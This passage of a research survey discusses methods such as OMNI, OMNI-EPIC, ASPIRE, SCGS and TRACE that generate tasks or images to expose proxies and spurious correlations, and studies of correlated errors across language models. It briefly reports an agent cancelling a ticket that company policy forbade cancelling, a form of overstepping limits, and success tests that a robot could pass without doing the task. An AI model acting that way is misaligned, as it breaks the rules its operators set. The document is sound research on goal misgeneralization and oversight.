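OMNI first estimates *learning progress*, which is how much the agent's success rate on a task has recently changed. It adjusts each success rate for how often random actions would succeed, then keeps two running averages, *p*<sub>recent</sub> and the slower-moving *p*<sub>gradual</sub>. Learning progress is

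|*f*(*p*<sub>recent</sub>) − *f*(*p*<sub>gradual</sub>)|, where *f*(*p*) = 0.9*p* / (*p* + 0.1(1 − 2*p*)).

The function *f* gives more weight to changes at low success rates. A change between 10% and 20% counts about 13 times as much as one between 80% and 90%. Drops count as much as gains, so the agent also gets more practice on tasks it is forgetting.

Next, a language model sorts the tasks into interesting and boring. OMNI starts with the task the agent does best, such as collecting wood, and labels it interesting. It then asks the language model which of the other tasks are boring for an agent that can already do this one. The model might label everything from "collect 2 wood" to "collect 10 wood" as boring. OMNI then takes the agent's best remaining task, such as placing a table, and repeats the process until every task has a label.

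Finally, OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001. If 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones all had the same learning progress, this would reduce the boring tasks' share of training from 86% to 0.6%.

### Results in Crafter and BabyAI

Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They removed the need to find food and fight enemies, which left 15 tasks such as collecting coal and making an iron pickaxe. They then added 90 tasks that required repeating one of them a set number of times and 1,023 impossible tasks on which the agent always scored zero.

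The second test used 1,364 tasks in BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball". Each task was a sequence of up to five instructions. In both tests, a task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table gives the median of ten runs.

| How the system picked tasks | Crafter, all tasks learned | Crafter, interesting tasks learned | BabyAI, tasks learned |
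|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 8 |

OMNI's agents also learned more of the numerical repeats, about 68 versus 46, although they rarely practised them. Skill at collecting one piece of iron evidently carries over to collecting several.

For comparison, the researchers built an oracle, a version of the system that used their own labels instead of the language model's. It accepted only the 15 original tasks in Crafter and only single instructions in BabyAI. OMNI did almost as well as the oracle in both, and the difference was statistically significant in only one of the comparisons.

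This near-match is weaker evidence of a general sense of interest than it may seem, because the prompts nearly gave the answer. GPT-3's prompt for judging the Crafter tasks included an example in which "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" were uninteresting to an agent that could already collect wood. GPT-4's prompt for judging the BabyAI tasks included examples explaining that recombinations of familiar instructions were not interesting.

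A simpler method did as well as GPT-3 on the numerical repeats. It grouped task descriptions by *sentence embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and treated tasks in the same group as repeats. GPT-3 had a clear advantage only when the researchers added combined tasks such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The simpler method treated these as new, although an agent that could do both parts had little left to learn.

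In a third test, GPT-4 invented its own tasks for a simulated kitchen, with no examples in the prompt. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with two when the system generated tasks at random and picked among them by learning progress. Many of the random tasks were odd sequences, such as breaking an egg, putting a potato in the sink and slicing bread, so the result may mainly show that GPT-4 can suggest tasks of reasonable difficulty. The researchers also scored each method only on tasks it had sampled, so the scores cover different sets of tasks.

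### What the judge did not know about the agent

One of the Crafter experiments shows how a sensible judgment of interest can hold an agent back. Zhang and colleagues added tasks with the same goal but different wording, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 labeled these boring. But the agent had no knowledge of English and received each task as a list of its words, so it had to learn separately what "gather" meant.

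With GPT-3's labels, the agent learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 it learned with learning progress alone. With labels from the oracle, which counted the reworded tasks as interesting, it learned 389. When the researchers told GPT-3 that the agent saw synonyms as completely different tasks, the agent learned 393 with GPT-3's labels.

The researchers could diagnose the problem because they had designed the agent's input. In preliminary trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 also changed their labels after analyzing a table of the agent's success rates, which differed between synonyms. These models are several generations old, and a current one might detect the problem sooner. It would still need information about the agent, because the words "gather wood" don't show that the agent can't read them.

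### OMNI-EPIC writes the tasks as well

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) combines a model of interestingness with environments written as code. It trains a simulated R2D2 robot that can drive, turn and jump. The system keeps an archive of tasks that agents have learned or failed to learn. The archive starts with three task descriptions from the researchers.

For each new task, OMNI-EPIC picks an archived task at random and retrieves similar ones, up to five learned and five failed. Claude 3 Opus uses these to describe a new task that should be learnable and interesting, which is the first interestingness check. The model then writes the simulated world, the reward and a success test as Python code. If the code crashes, the model gets the error message and up to five attempts to fix the code.

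In a second check, GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive, and the system discards the task if GPT-4o finds it uninteresting. Otherwise, an agent trains on the task, starting from the policy that learned the most similar earlier task. If the agent fails the success test, a language model revises the environment, for example by removing obstacles. If the agent still fails, the task goes into the archive as a failure.

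With the same amount of training per task, agents that reused earlier policies learned a median of 63.2% of the tasks, compared with 36.8% for agents that started from scratch.

To measure diversity, the researchers converted each task's description and code into an embedding, reduced this to two dimensions and counted how many squares of a grid the tasks occupied. OMNI-EPIC's tasks occupied significantly more squares than those from versions without the archive or without the interestingness checks. However, these runs had no learning agent and treated every task as solved. Each version was also run only three times, and if two versions were equally good, all three OMNI-EPIC runs would still beat all three of the other's one time in 20. In shorter runs with real training, the differences were not always significant.

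A task can be interesting and still have a faulty success test. When 50 people judged videos of the robot, their judgments matched the result of the success code 72.7% of the time. One published task asks the robot to push a cube into a target zone, but its success test measures the distance from the robot to the zone. A robot that drove into the zone without the cube would pass, and most of the reward for pushing has the same error. In another task, touching a wall counts as jumping on top of it.

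Faldor and colleagues trained a separate agent for each task and state that they provide no evidence of generalization across tasks. They never tested an agent in another environment where a proxy it had learned would fail, so their results can't show whether training on interesting tasks makes agents less reliant on proxies.

### Scoring progress with the same kind of judge

Researchers who want a system to invent tasks indefinitely need a way to measure its progress. An earlier measure, ANNECS, counts the environments that were neither too easy nor too hard when created and that the system eventually solved. Faldor and colleagues' measure, ANNECS-OMNI, adds the condition that a language model must classify the task as interesting compared with those already solved.

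This measure is partly circular, which gives OMNI-EPIC an advantage. OMNI-EPIC discards any task that a language model classifies as uninteresting, and the measure then uses a language model to judge whether the remaining tasks are interesting. The extra condition excluded none of OMNI-EPIC's tasks, so its ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI scores were identical.

OMNI-EPIC also scored significantly higher than the other versions on plain ANNECS, so the comparison doesn't depend entirely on this circular condition. But the paper treats the steady rise in ANNECS-OMNI as evidence that the system kept creating meaningfully new tasks. If the judge misses some kinds of meaningful change, that error could affect both which tasks the system keeps and how the researchers score them. For example, a system that never varied the position of a goal would lose no points if the judge rated such changes as trivial.

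Using a different judge for scoring reduces the problem. *Caesar* (2026), which presents an agent that explores the web to write creative answers, measures how much judges favour models from their own family. A Gemini judge scored its own family's full answers 1.35 points higher than the other judges did, and a Claude judge 0.98 points higher. Because the agent runs on GPT-5.2, the researchers recalculated the results without the GPT-5.2 judge, and the agent still came first.

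A judge model from another company may still share many of the same standards, because it was probably trained on much of the same human writing. A score that doesn't depend on judgments of interestingness, such as success in environments where a suspected proxy fails, would be more independent.

### How well models predict human interest

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether language models rate the same things as interesting as people do. It compared ratings from 12 language models with those from 63 people recruited online, who scored mathematics problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. The models' average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's averages. Ratings from one half of the human group predicted the other half's about as well, accounting for 72% of the variation. These figures are imprecise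 because there were only 18 problems.

The models were worse at matching how much people disagreed with one another. GPT-5 and o3 were among the furthest from the human spread of ratings, and Mistral 7B, a small and much less capable model, was the closest. Combining ratings from several models gave a spread that differed from the human one about as much as two halves of the human group differed from each other. A system could therefore have several models rate each task and keep a task if any of them rated it interesting.

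Reasoning models' interest ratings also tracked difficulty much more closely than people's did. The models' difficulty ratings accounted for at least 90% of the variation in their interest ratings, compared with an average of 47% for individual people. If this holds for training environments, such a model may undervalue a change that makes a level different but no harder.

Judgments of novelty can also depend heavily on the prompt. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested how well language models judge the novelty of research ideas. On a set that mixed human and generated ideas, one prompt change improved GPT-5.4's performance by 15.6 points and another lowered it by 37.0. Changing only the wording of an interestingness filter's prompt could therefore change which tasks it keeps.

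A model may also recognize something famous instead of judging its merits. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) raises this concern about mathematics, where a model may remember which results became well known. A model that judges training environments could similarly favour tasks that resemble popular video games, which would tend to repeat the choices of human designers. OMNI-EPIC's prompt already suggests video games as inspiration.

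Herrmann and Schmidhuber raise a more basic objection: a task that would teach a person something may teach an artificial learner nothing, and vice versa, because the two have different architectures and existing knowledge. A language model also cannot directly observe what it could itself learn next, so it has to rely on outside signs. OMNI's synonym experiment is a small example of the first problem, since the agent learned something from a task that would teach an English speaker nothing.

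Herrmann and Schmidhuber propose defining interest as expected *compression progress*, meaning how much more compactly the learner will be able to describe its experience. In their theoretical model, the chance of further progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough. Their results concern programs that generate strings of data, not agents in games. If applied to agents, a rule based on recent progress could overlook a proxy, because an agent that has stopped improving may have learned either the task or the wrong goal.

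### When a dull variation separates the goal from a proxy

Filtering out trivial tasks conflicts with breaking proxies. Faldor and colleagues' example of tasks that are learnable but not meaningful is "kicking a ball into a goal at slightly different positions". In CoinRun, however, moving the coin separates getting the coin from reaching the end of the level. A level with the coin a few squares to the left looks like a repeat to a person who already understands that the coin is the goal, but it may be the only kind of level that distinguishes the two goals for an agent that has learned to run right.

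Suppose OMNI had one task with the coin at the far right and ten with the coin moved slightly, all with the same learning progress. If the language model labeled those ten boring, they would together get about 1% of training instead of 91%. That is well below the roughly 10% that agents needed in two of the maze games from Abdel Sadek and colleagues.

Learning progress might not favour the moved coins either. An agent that runs right and often hits the coin by accident has a steady success rate, so its learning progress is close to zero.

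This conflict is only an argument so far, because none of the studies of OMNI or OMNI-EPIC tested whether the filter makes agents rely more on proxies. It might not, since a judge that favours new settings could also break some proxies. For example, OMNI-EPIC produced several object-retrieval tasks, set outdoors, in connected rooms and on two levels joined by a ramp. An agent trained on all of them would have less reason to associate the object with one kind of place. The filter is more likely to remove changes that seem too small to matter.

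Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem in theory, because regret depends on how far the agent falls short, not on how the level looks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training brings an agent's worst-case expected regret within ε of the minimum, the agent will score within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the available levels. But the guarantee no longer covers levels with moved coins if an interestingness filter discards them before levels are chosen by regret.

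### Two ways to keep the small variations

One possible remedy is to tell the judge about proxies. The synonym experiment suggests this could work, since one extra fact about the agent was enough to correct GPT-3's labels. But a designer who can name the coin's position as a proxy could vary it without the judge's help. The judge would be more useful if it could identify which small changes matter from a general warning, such as that the agent may have learned to go to the usual place instead of to the object.

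Another approach is to keep the dull variation inside each task, so that the judge never has to approve it. Zhang and colleagues did this in two of their three environments. Crafter's landscape changes every episode, and BabyAI's objects appear in random places. The judge only decides whether "pick up an object" is worth learning, and a program places the object. Truong and colleagues did something similar in PlayTrain, which has no interestingness judge. Every generated game must accept a random seed when it restarts, and each training episode uses a new seed.

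A random seed varies only what the program's author chose to randomize. In CoinRun, that did not include the coin's position. OMNI kept every object in its simulated kitchen in a fixed place, so an agent told to find an apple could learn to go to a particular spot without recognizing apples.

OMNI-EPIC's tasks were inconsistent in whether they randomized positions. The faulty cube task places the robot, the cube and the target zone at random in every episode, but a search-and-rescue task puts the person to be rescued in a location that is "fixed for now". The language model may produce fixed layouts because it is instructed to be specific about where objects are in relation to the robot. Asking it to randomize every position that doesn't define the task would be an easy change, but it wouldn't cover other kinds of proxies, such as colour or sound.

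Dreaming in Code has no separate interestingness check, but small variations could lose out there too, because of its instruction to avoid "sideways" robustness.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied how methods that maximize diversity or learnability affect goal misgeneralization. Researchers could test the conflict directly in CoinRun. They would describe levels with the coin in different places to a model of interestingness, train agents with and without its filter, and compare how often the agents collected a moved coin. To find out how much a designer has to know in advance, they could also give the model no warning, a general warning about proxies, or the name of the actual proxy.

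## Proposals guided by the learner's errors

A proposer can look for what the learner's failures have in common instead of guessing what the learner might have picked up. Feedback can matter a great deal. In Mitsides and colleagues' Craftax experiments, the generated levels lost their advantage over ordinary training when the language model received neither the agent's results nor a parent level.

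### How ASPIRE provokes errors

ASPIRE, the system from Ghosh and colleagues, edits images until a classifier makes a mistake. Its algorithm starts from images the classifier gets right, although the paper's introduction describes them as ones it gets wrong. Correctly classified images are more likely to contain the proxies, and a new mistake after an edit probably comes from the edit.

ASPIRE first uses a captioning model to describe each image. GPT-4 then lists the objects and the background in the caption, leaving out the class, and suggests a contrasting background. For a caption about a man with two dogs and a sled in the snow, it lists the man, the dogs and the snow, and suggests a desert. Other models erase one object at a time and fill in the gap, and InstructPix2Pix separately changes the background. If the classifier gets an edited image wrong, ASPIRE records the feature that the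 edit removed.

ASPIRE merges similar phrases, such as "dog" and "two dogs", and keeps the three most frequent for each class. It then adapts Stable Diffusion to the edited images so that it generates new training images without the features those phrases describe. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The third column shows results for a comparison method that adds generated images without trying to remove any feature.

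| Dataset | Ordinary training | With other generated images | With ASPIRE | GroupDRO | GroupDRO with ASPIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.4% | 75.7% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 92.8% |
| Celebrity portraits | 43.4% | 45.7% | 50.5% | 88.9% | 90.1% |
| Big and small dogs | 42.3% | 46.8% | 51.6% | 75.4% | 78.7% |
| Hard ImageNet | 12.6% | 23.3% | 50.1% | 65.6% | 67.4% |

The largest gain was on Hard ImageNet, which has 15 classes with several proxies each. All 19,097 of its training images contain the usual cues, so only the edited images could provide examples without them. Ghosh and colleagues also added as many images as the original dataset contained, compared with only about 240 for Waterbirds. GroupDRO alone did better than ASPIRE with ordinary training, even on Hard ImageNet, though it is unclear what groups it balanced there, since that dataset has no group labels.

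Some of the features ASPIRE found are doubtful. For the class "space bar", it listed the keyboard, the number pad and the mouse. Erasing a keyboard also erases its space bar, so a mistake on the edited image doesn't reveal a shortcut.

Editing one feature at a time can also miss shortcuts when any one of them is enough for the classifier to answer correctly. For example, a classifier might recognize a volleyball from either a player or a beach. If ASPIRE erases only the player or changes only the beach, the other cue remains, so the classifier is still right and ASPIRE records neither shortcut. Testing combinations would catch this, but 20 candidate features have 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations.

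### Starting from where the classifier looks

Spurious Correlations Guided Synthesis (SCGS) uses the classifier's existing mistakes and never names a feature. In *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2024) collect the training images that an ordinary classifier gets wrong. They group these images by similarity within each class, hoping that each group reflects a different proxy, and sample from every group.

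For each sampled image, Grad-CAM++ produces a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to the wrong answer. SCGS keeps those regions and has Stable Diffusion repaint the rest, using the correct label as the prompt. If the classifier mistook a dog for a cat because the dog was on a bed, SCGS keeps the bed and Stable Diffusion paints a new dog around it. Training on the new image weakens the classifier's association between beds and cats.

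| Dataset | Ordinary training | Img2Img on the same mistakes | SCGS | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs (MetaShift) | 62.2% | 68.8% | 75.3% | 66.0% |
| Waterbirds | 68.8% | 73.5% | 77.9% | 90.6% |
| Celebrity portraits | 45.6% | 64.5% | 69.6% | 86.3% |

These figures are also worst-group accuracies. Redrawing the misclassified images without a heatmap produced about half the gain on the first two datasets and most of it on the portraits. The paper's text gives the gain on the portraits as 9.7 points, but its results show 24.0. On Waterbirds, SCGS and ASPIRE scored within a point of each other and well below GroupDRO, which uses group labels.

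SCGS keeps a region of the picture, so it can preserve a proxy that no caption mentions. A heatmap is less useful for a proxy that covers the whole image, such as blur or a colour cast. The method also depends on the network making mistakes on the training set, and a large network may not make any. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 100% training accuracy in every Waterbirds group, which would have left SCGS with nothing to edit.

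Later systems use language models for more of the work. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates images of the rare cases that an error-analysis method has identified, and uses a vision-language model to discard unsuitable ones. *Instruct Where the Model Fails* (Ma, Chen and colleagues) uses GPT-4o to compare misclassified real images with generated ones between rounds of training. If GPT-4o can describe the difference, it rewrites the generator's prompt. This can correct a generator that produces pictures of butterflies when prompted for "papillon", a breed of dog. The researchers tested this method on learning new classes from a few examples, not on known proxies.

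### TRACE and agents' missing skills

*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) turns the failures of a language-model agent into training environments. The agent first attempts a set of tasks. Another language model examines the attempts and lists the capabilities the tasks seem to require. For each attempt, it then marks every capability as unnecessary, present or lacking.

TRACE keeps a capability if it was lacking in at least 10% of failed attempts, and if the agent lacked it at least 20 percentage points more often in failures than in successes. The second condition excludes weaknesses that seem to make little difference to the outcome. On τ²-Bench, a set of 164 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, the agent most often had trouble with four things:

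- reading structured records
- giving tools the right inputs
- finishing requests with several steps
- checking whether company policy allowed an action

In one case, a customer asked to cancel a basic economy ticket that didn't qualify for cancellation, and the agent cancelled it without checking. The booking software didn't enforce the policy.

A language model then writes a separate environment for each capability. Each environment keeps the benchmark's tool formats but generates new customers, records and requests from random seeds, and code checks the result. The prompt specifies tasks that the untrained agent would solve about 30–60% of the time. Reinforcement learning trains a small set of extra weights for each environment, and a trained selector chooses among these sets as the agent writes.

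The table shows success rates for an agent based on Qwen3-30B-A3B. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems.

| Method | τ²-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.9% | 26.0% |
| Training on varied public examples | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Capabilities described in an optimized prompt | 39.6% | 31.0% |
| TRACE with one capability | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| TRACE | 48.2% | 41.0% |

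The optimized prompt used the capabilities that TRACE had found, so the extra gain came from practising them. A stronger agent, Qwen3.6-27B, improved less, from 50.0% to 59.1% on τ²-Bench and from 68.0% to 73.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

The software result is better evidence of generalization, because TRACE analyzed failures on a separate set of software tasks, whereas for customer service it analyzed failures on τ²-Bench itself. Training for τ²-Bench also raised the agent's average score on ToolSandBox, another test of tool use, from 0.411 to 0.482 out of 1. But the agent got a perfect score in only 20 of 129 scenarios, up from 19 before training.

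### Failures that mislead the proposer

A recorded failure may be a mistake in the label. Suppose 5% of the labels in a yes/no dataset are wrong, and a model answers 95% of all the questions correctly. Out of 1,000 questions, it will get about 48 of the correctly labelled ones wrong. It will also give the right answer to about 48 of the 50 mislabelled ones, and these will count as failures too, so about half of its recorded failures will be labelling errors.

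Qi and Wang (2026), in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, found a similar problem in the failures they collected from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. Of 100 sampled failures, only 45 were clear model errors, 37 had wrong labels, and 18 were ambiguous. To filter out such cases, they had three other models answer each question without seeing its label, and kept a failure only if the majority agreed with the label.

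They then trained the model on different sets of question pairs and tested it on 747 pairs that a person had labelled independently.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 87.4% |
| Failures without checks | 80.8% |
| Checked failures | 92.4% |
| Checked pairs drawn at random | 92.0% |

Checking the labels mattered much more than selecting failures. Selecting failures had a small advantage over random pairs, within the margin of error, but it raised accuracy by 8.5 points on other questions that the original model had failed.

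Selecting failures also created a new shortcut. Some questions were negated, such as whether there was *no* toaster in a picture. Only 6.1% of the negated questions in the checked training set were about absent objects, so the model could usually get the answer from the wording alone. Accuracy on negated questions about absent objects fell from 88.0% to 65.9% after training on checked failures, and to 4.0% after training on unchecked ones. A proposer that collects errors therefore has to check what else those errors have in common.

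### Proxies that cause no errors

Even when errors are labelled perfectly, they reveal a proxy only if the proxy sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 bird photographs, and one classifier looks only at the bird while another looks only at the background. If the background matches the bird in every photograph, both classifiers are always right, so their answers can't be used to tell them apart. A validation set drawn from the same photographs has the same problem.

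The table shows what happens when some photographs break the correlation. It assumes that 2,000 of the 10,000 photographs are set aside for validation, that these include the same share of exceptions as the rest, and that the background-only classifier makes another 40 validation errors for unrelated reasons, such as blur.

| Photographs that break the correlation | Informative cases in all 10,000 | Informative cases in validation | Share of validation errors caused by the background |
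|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 100 | 20 | 33% |
| 5% | 500 | 100 | 71% |

At 5%, most of the errors show a bird on the wrong background, and a language model given a dozen of them could probably identify the pattern. At 1%, only about four of the dozen would show it. At 0%, the errors would show only blurred pictures, so a language model could not identify the pattern even if it studied all of them.

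The same argument applies to agents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that training can't penalize an agent for optimally pursuing a proxy goal if the levels don't distinguish that goal from the true one. TRACE found that its agent failed to check company policy because some of the benchmark's customers made requests that the policy forbids. If every request had been allowed, an agent that never checked would have lost no points, and there would have been no basis for keeping that capability in TRACE.

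Success rates and learnability scores don't solve this problem, because they measure only how hard a task is for the learner. An agent might fail half of its attempts at one CoinRun level because of the monsters, and half at another because it runs past the coin. Both levels have a learnability of 0.25, but only the second exposes the proxy.

Regret can reveal the difference when a level separates the two goals, but the usual estimates depend on the learner's attempts. One common method subtracts the agent's current average score on a level from its best score so far on that level. If the agent has never reached a moved coin, both scores are zero, so the estimated regret is also zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues saw a related failure in a game where agents tended to collect more keys than they needed to open chests. High scores were rare in the levels that exposed this habit, and the most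 flexible search method did worse than plain randomization when it used these estimates, but much better when it used exact regret.

### Creating the missing exceptions

Data from another source can supply exceptions to a proxy that no one has identified yet. If a second clinic never puts rulers in its photographs, a classifier that relies on rulers will miss malignant lesions there, and the errors may lead someone to the cause. But the second clinic may also have different cameras, lighting and patients, so the errors will have several possible explanations. And if both clinics put rulers beside suspicious lesions, the new data won't expose the shortcut. The test set for Hard ImageNet avoided this problem because its collectors already had a list of the usual cues and deliberately looked for 375 photographs without them.

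Deliberate edits can create exceptions to a pattern that has none in the dataset, as ASPIRE did, and changing one feature at a time makes the resulting errors easier to interpret, but someone still has to choose the edits. ASPIRE, like ALIA, is limited to what its captions mention, and the text edits in UNMASK test only patterns that the system has already proposed.

Some edits don't require anyone to name the feature first. A program could divide each photograph into a 10-by-10 grid and cover one square at a time, which takes 100 edits per image. This might reveal that the learner relies on a small ruler, even if nobody had thought of rulers. It would probably miss a long ruler that crosses several squares, and it would miss the colour of the lighting unless someone added an edit for that.

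## Whether language models share designers' blind spots

Covering a photograph one square at a time needs no words, but most of the methods so far rely on a language model to name what to vary. If the model overlooks the same features as the designer, its list will add little. A simple argument suggests that it will:

1. Language models learn mostly from what people write.
2. People seldom write about features they overlook or take for granted.
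3. A model asked what to vary will therefore tend to omit the features that people omit.

The premise is largely true, although models that also train on images can learn things nobody described. The evidence is more mixed on what people omit and what models then omit.

### What people leave out of their writing

Researchers call the habit of not stating the obvious *reporting bias*. Someone posting a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to count the people in it. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B, a collection of captioned images, describe where one visible thing is in relation to another, while 3.2% contain the word "black". Caption writers are just as unlikely to mention what is absent, so someone captioning a photograph of a harmless lesion probably won't mention that there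 is no ruler.

Larger collections have the same gaps, because the people writing the captions have the same habits. Kamath and colleagues found that models did not learn to reason reliably about positions, counts, absences and the order of events, even when they were larger or were trained on more data or on captions translated from other languages. Captions written by language models had similar gaps, which matters for systems such as ALIA and ASPIRE that take their list of features from captions. But annotators given more detailed instructions mentioned counts and positions two to three times as often when describing the same photographs. A designer could likewise ask a model directly about things that captions skip, such as what stays the same in every picture.

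Models can also learn some facts that people rarely state. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked people about the colours of 521 common objects and found that language models' answers followed the text more closely than they followed people's perceptions. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that much larger models showed less of this bias. People rarely write that bananas are yellow, but they may describe a car as banana-yellow, so the text contains indirect evidence of the fruit's colour. A correlation that nobody has noticed may leave no such evidence.

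### One designer's blind spot and another field's common knowledge

One designer's blind spot may be common knowledge in another field, which the argument overlooks by treating "people" as a single group. A programmer building a pneumonia detector may not know that hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to move, but radiographers routinely write about it. Another text might explain how images from portable machines differ from other X-rays. A model could combine the two facts and suggest the type of machine as a confound, even if no author had made the connection. This is plausible, but the studies of confound lists described earlier didn't test it.

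People also write about proxies after discovering them. The ruler is in the literature because a classifier once relied on it, so a new designer can learn about earlier designers' mistakes from a model trained on that literature. The model is less useful for anticipating mistakes that nobody has made yet.

One result from Huntington-Klein and Murray's heart-trial test suggests that models favour familiar kinds of answer. When asked directly, the models often accepted variables that the 2024 experts had considered and then dropped for lack of evidence. They accepted variables those experts had added far less readily. The models may have accepted the dropped variables because they resembled typical confounders, and many experts probably start from that resemblance too.

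### Knowing a feature and listing it

A model may have learned about portable X-ray machines in training and still leave them off its list of things to vary. *Inside-Out* (2025) measured a similar gap in three language models by comparing their outputs with what could be read from their internal activity. The internal measure ranked correct answers above wrong ones more reliably than any method based on outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%. In some cases the internal measure clearly favoured the right answer, but the model practically never gave it, even in 1,000 attempts.

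These were factual questions with definite answers. A request for confounds has many valid answers, so any given confound may be more likely to appear, but there are also more alternatives that could appear instead.

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) suggests why models leave out much of what they know. People know different things, so a birdwatcher and a software engineer start from different places when they look for ideas. A language model learns from both but blends their writing into one distribution, and it tends to start from the most typical part of that distribution unless the prompt points it elsewhere.

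### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They collected 50 answers to each request from every model and compared the answers' embeddings. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

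Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, replied that these figures needed a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.11. Two answers to the same request will be alike even when their ideas differ, as when one compares time to a river and the other compares it to a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. The corresponding share in the original study was 61.2% for pairs of answers to the same request, so some convergence remains.

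Neither study shows whether people would be more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of human answers but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. The other 36 comparisons were much less common, and most appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors.

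In a list of confounds, the equivalent of the river would be something like "background" or "lighting", which a designer has probably thought of already. Rarer suggestions are more valuable, but asking for one answer seldom produces them. SpurLens started with 32 candidates per class, so it probably produced more rare answers than the metaphor experiment did. Experiments that ask for a single answer may therefore overstate how similar two long lists would be.

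The test of unmeasured confounders in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* measures overlap more directly, though on a small scale. Each of the four models named three confounders for the smoking study, and two of the three were the same in every list. A designer who consulted all four models would therefore have found at most six different confounders, compared with three from a single model. The overlap isn't necessarily a fault, since a good list of three should contain the most important risk factors.

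### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

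Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)/(1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>).

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often two models agree, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often they would agree if they were just as accurate but made mistakes independently. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.42.

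Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that κ rose with accuracy. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar mistakes, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of the trend. The researchers warn that models may develop shared blind spots just as people rely on them more to check other models.

Later studies have found strong correlations between models in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. *Hidden Clones* (2026) calculates that 17 models that answer questions about images together had the statistical power of fewer than three independent voters.

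If misses on confound lists were also correlated at 0.77, and each model missed 30% of the proxies, the earlier formula implies that a second model would catch only about 16% of those the first had missed. But it is uncertain how far these results carry over. In a multiple-choice test, an attractive wrong option can lead many models to the same mistake, and listing confounds involves no such options. More importantly, these studies compare models with each other, and two models with identical blind spots could still catch everything a particular designer missed.

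### The range of ideas from people and models

Studies of brainstorming have compared language models with people. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 students' ideas for products costing under $50 with ideas from several language models. It measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between the ideas' embeddings.

| Source of ideas | Diversity |
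|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with randomly generated personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the most diverse single model | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o | 0.679 |
| A pool of ideas after repeated requests to make them bolder | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea from each separate session | 0.452 |

GPT-4o was least diverse when each session gave only one idea, which is another reason to ask for a long list. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because many of the revised products gained a scent. In a reanalysis of data from earlier studies, models' ideas were less diverse in every comparison.

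Models tend to describe different ideas in similar language, which can exaggerate such gaps. Terwiesch and colleagues found that 80–90% of the original gap remained after a model had rephrased all the ideas. Deng and colleagues avoided the problem by sorting ideas into categories. They asked 99 people and 99 sessions of GPT-4o for ten fitness products each, then classified the products by type of exercise or health goal, psychological need served, and form. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of these categories, compared with 89 for GPT-4o's.

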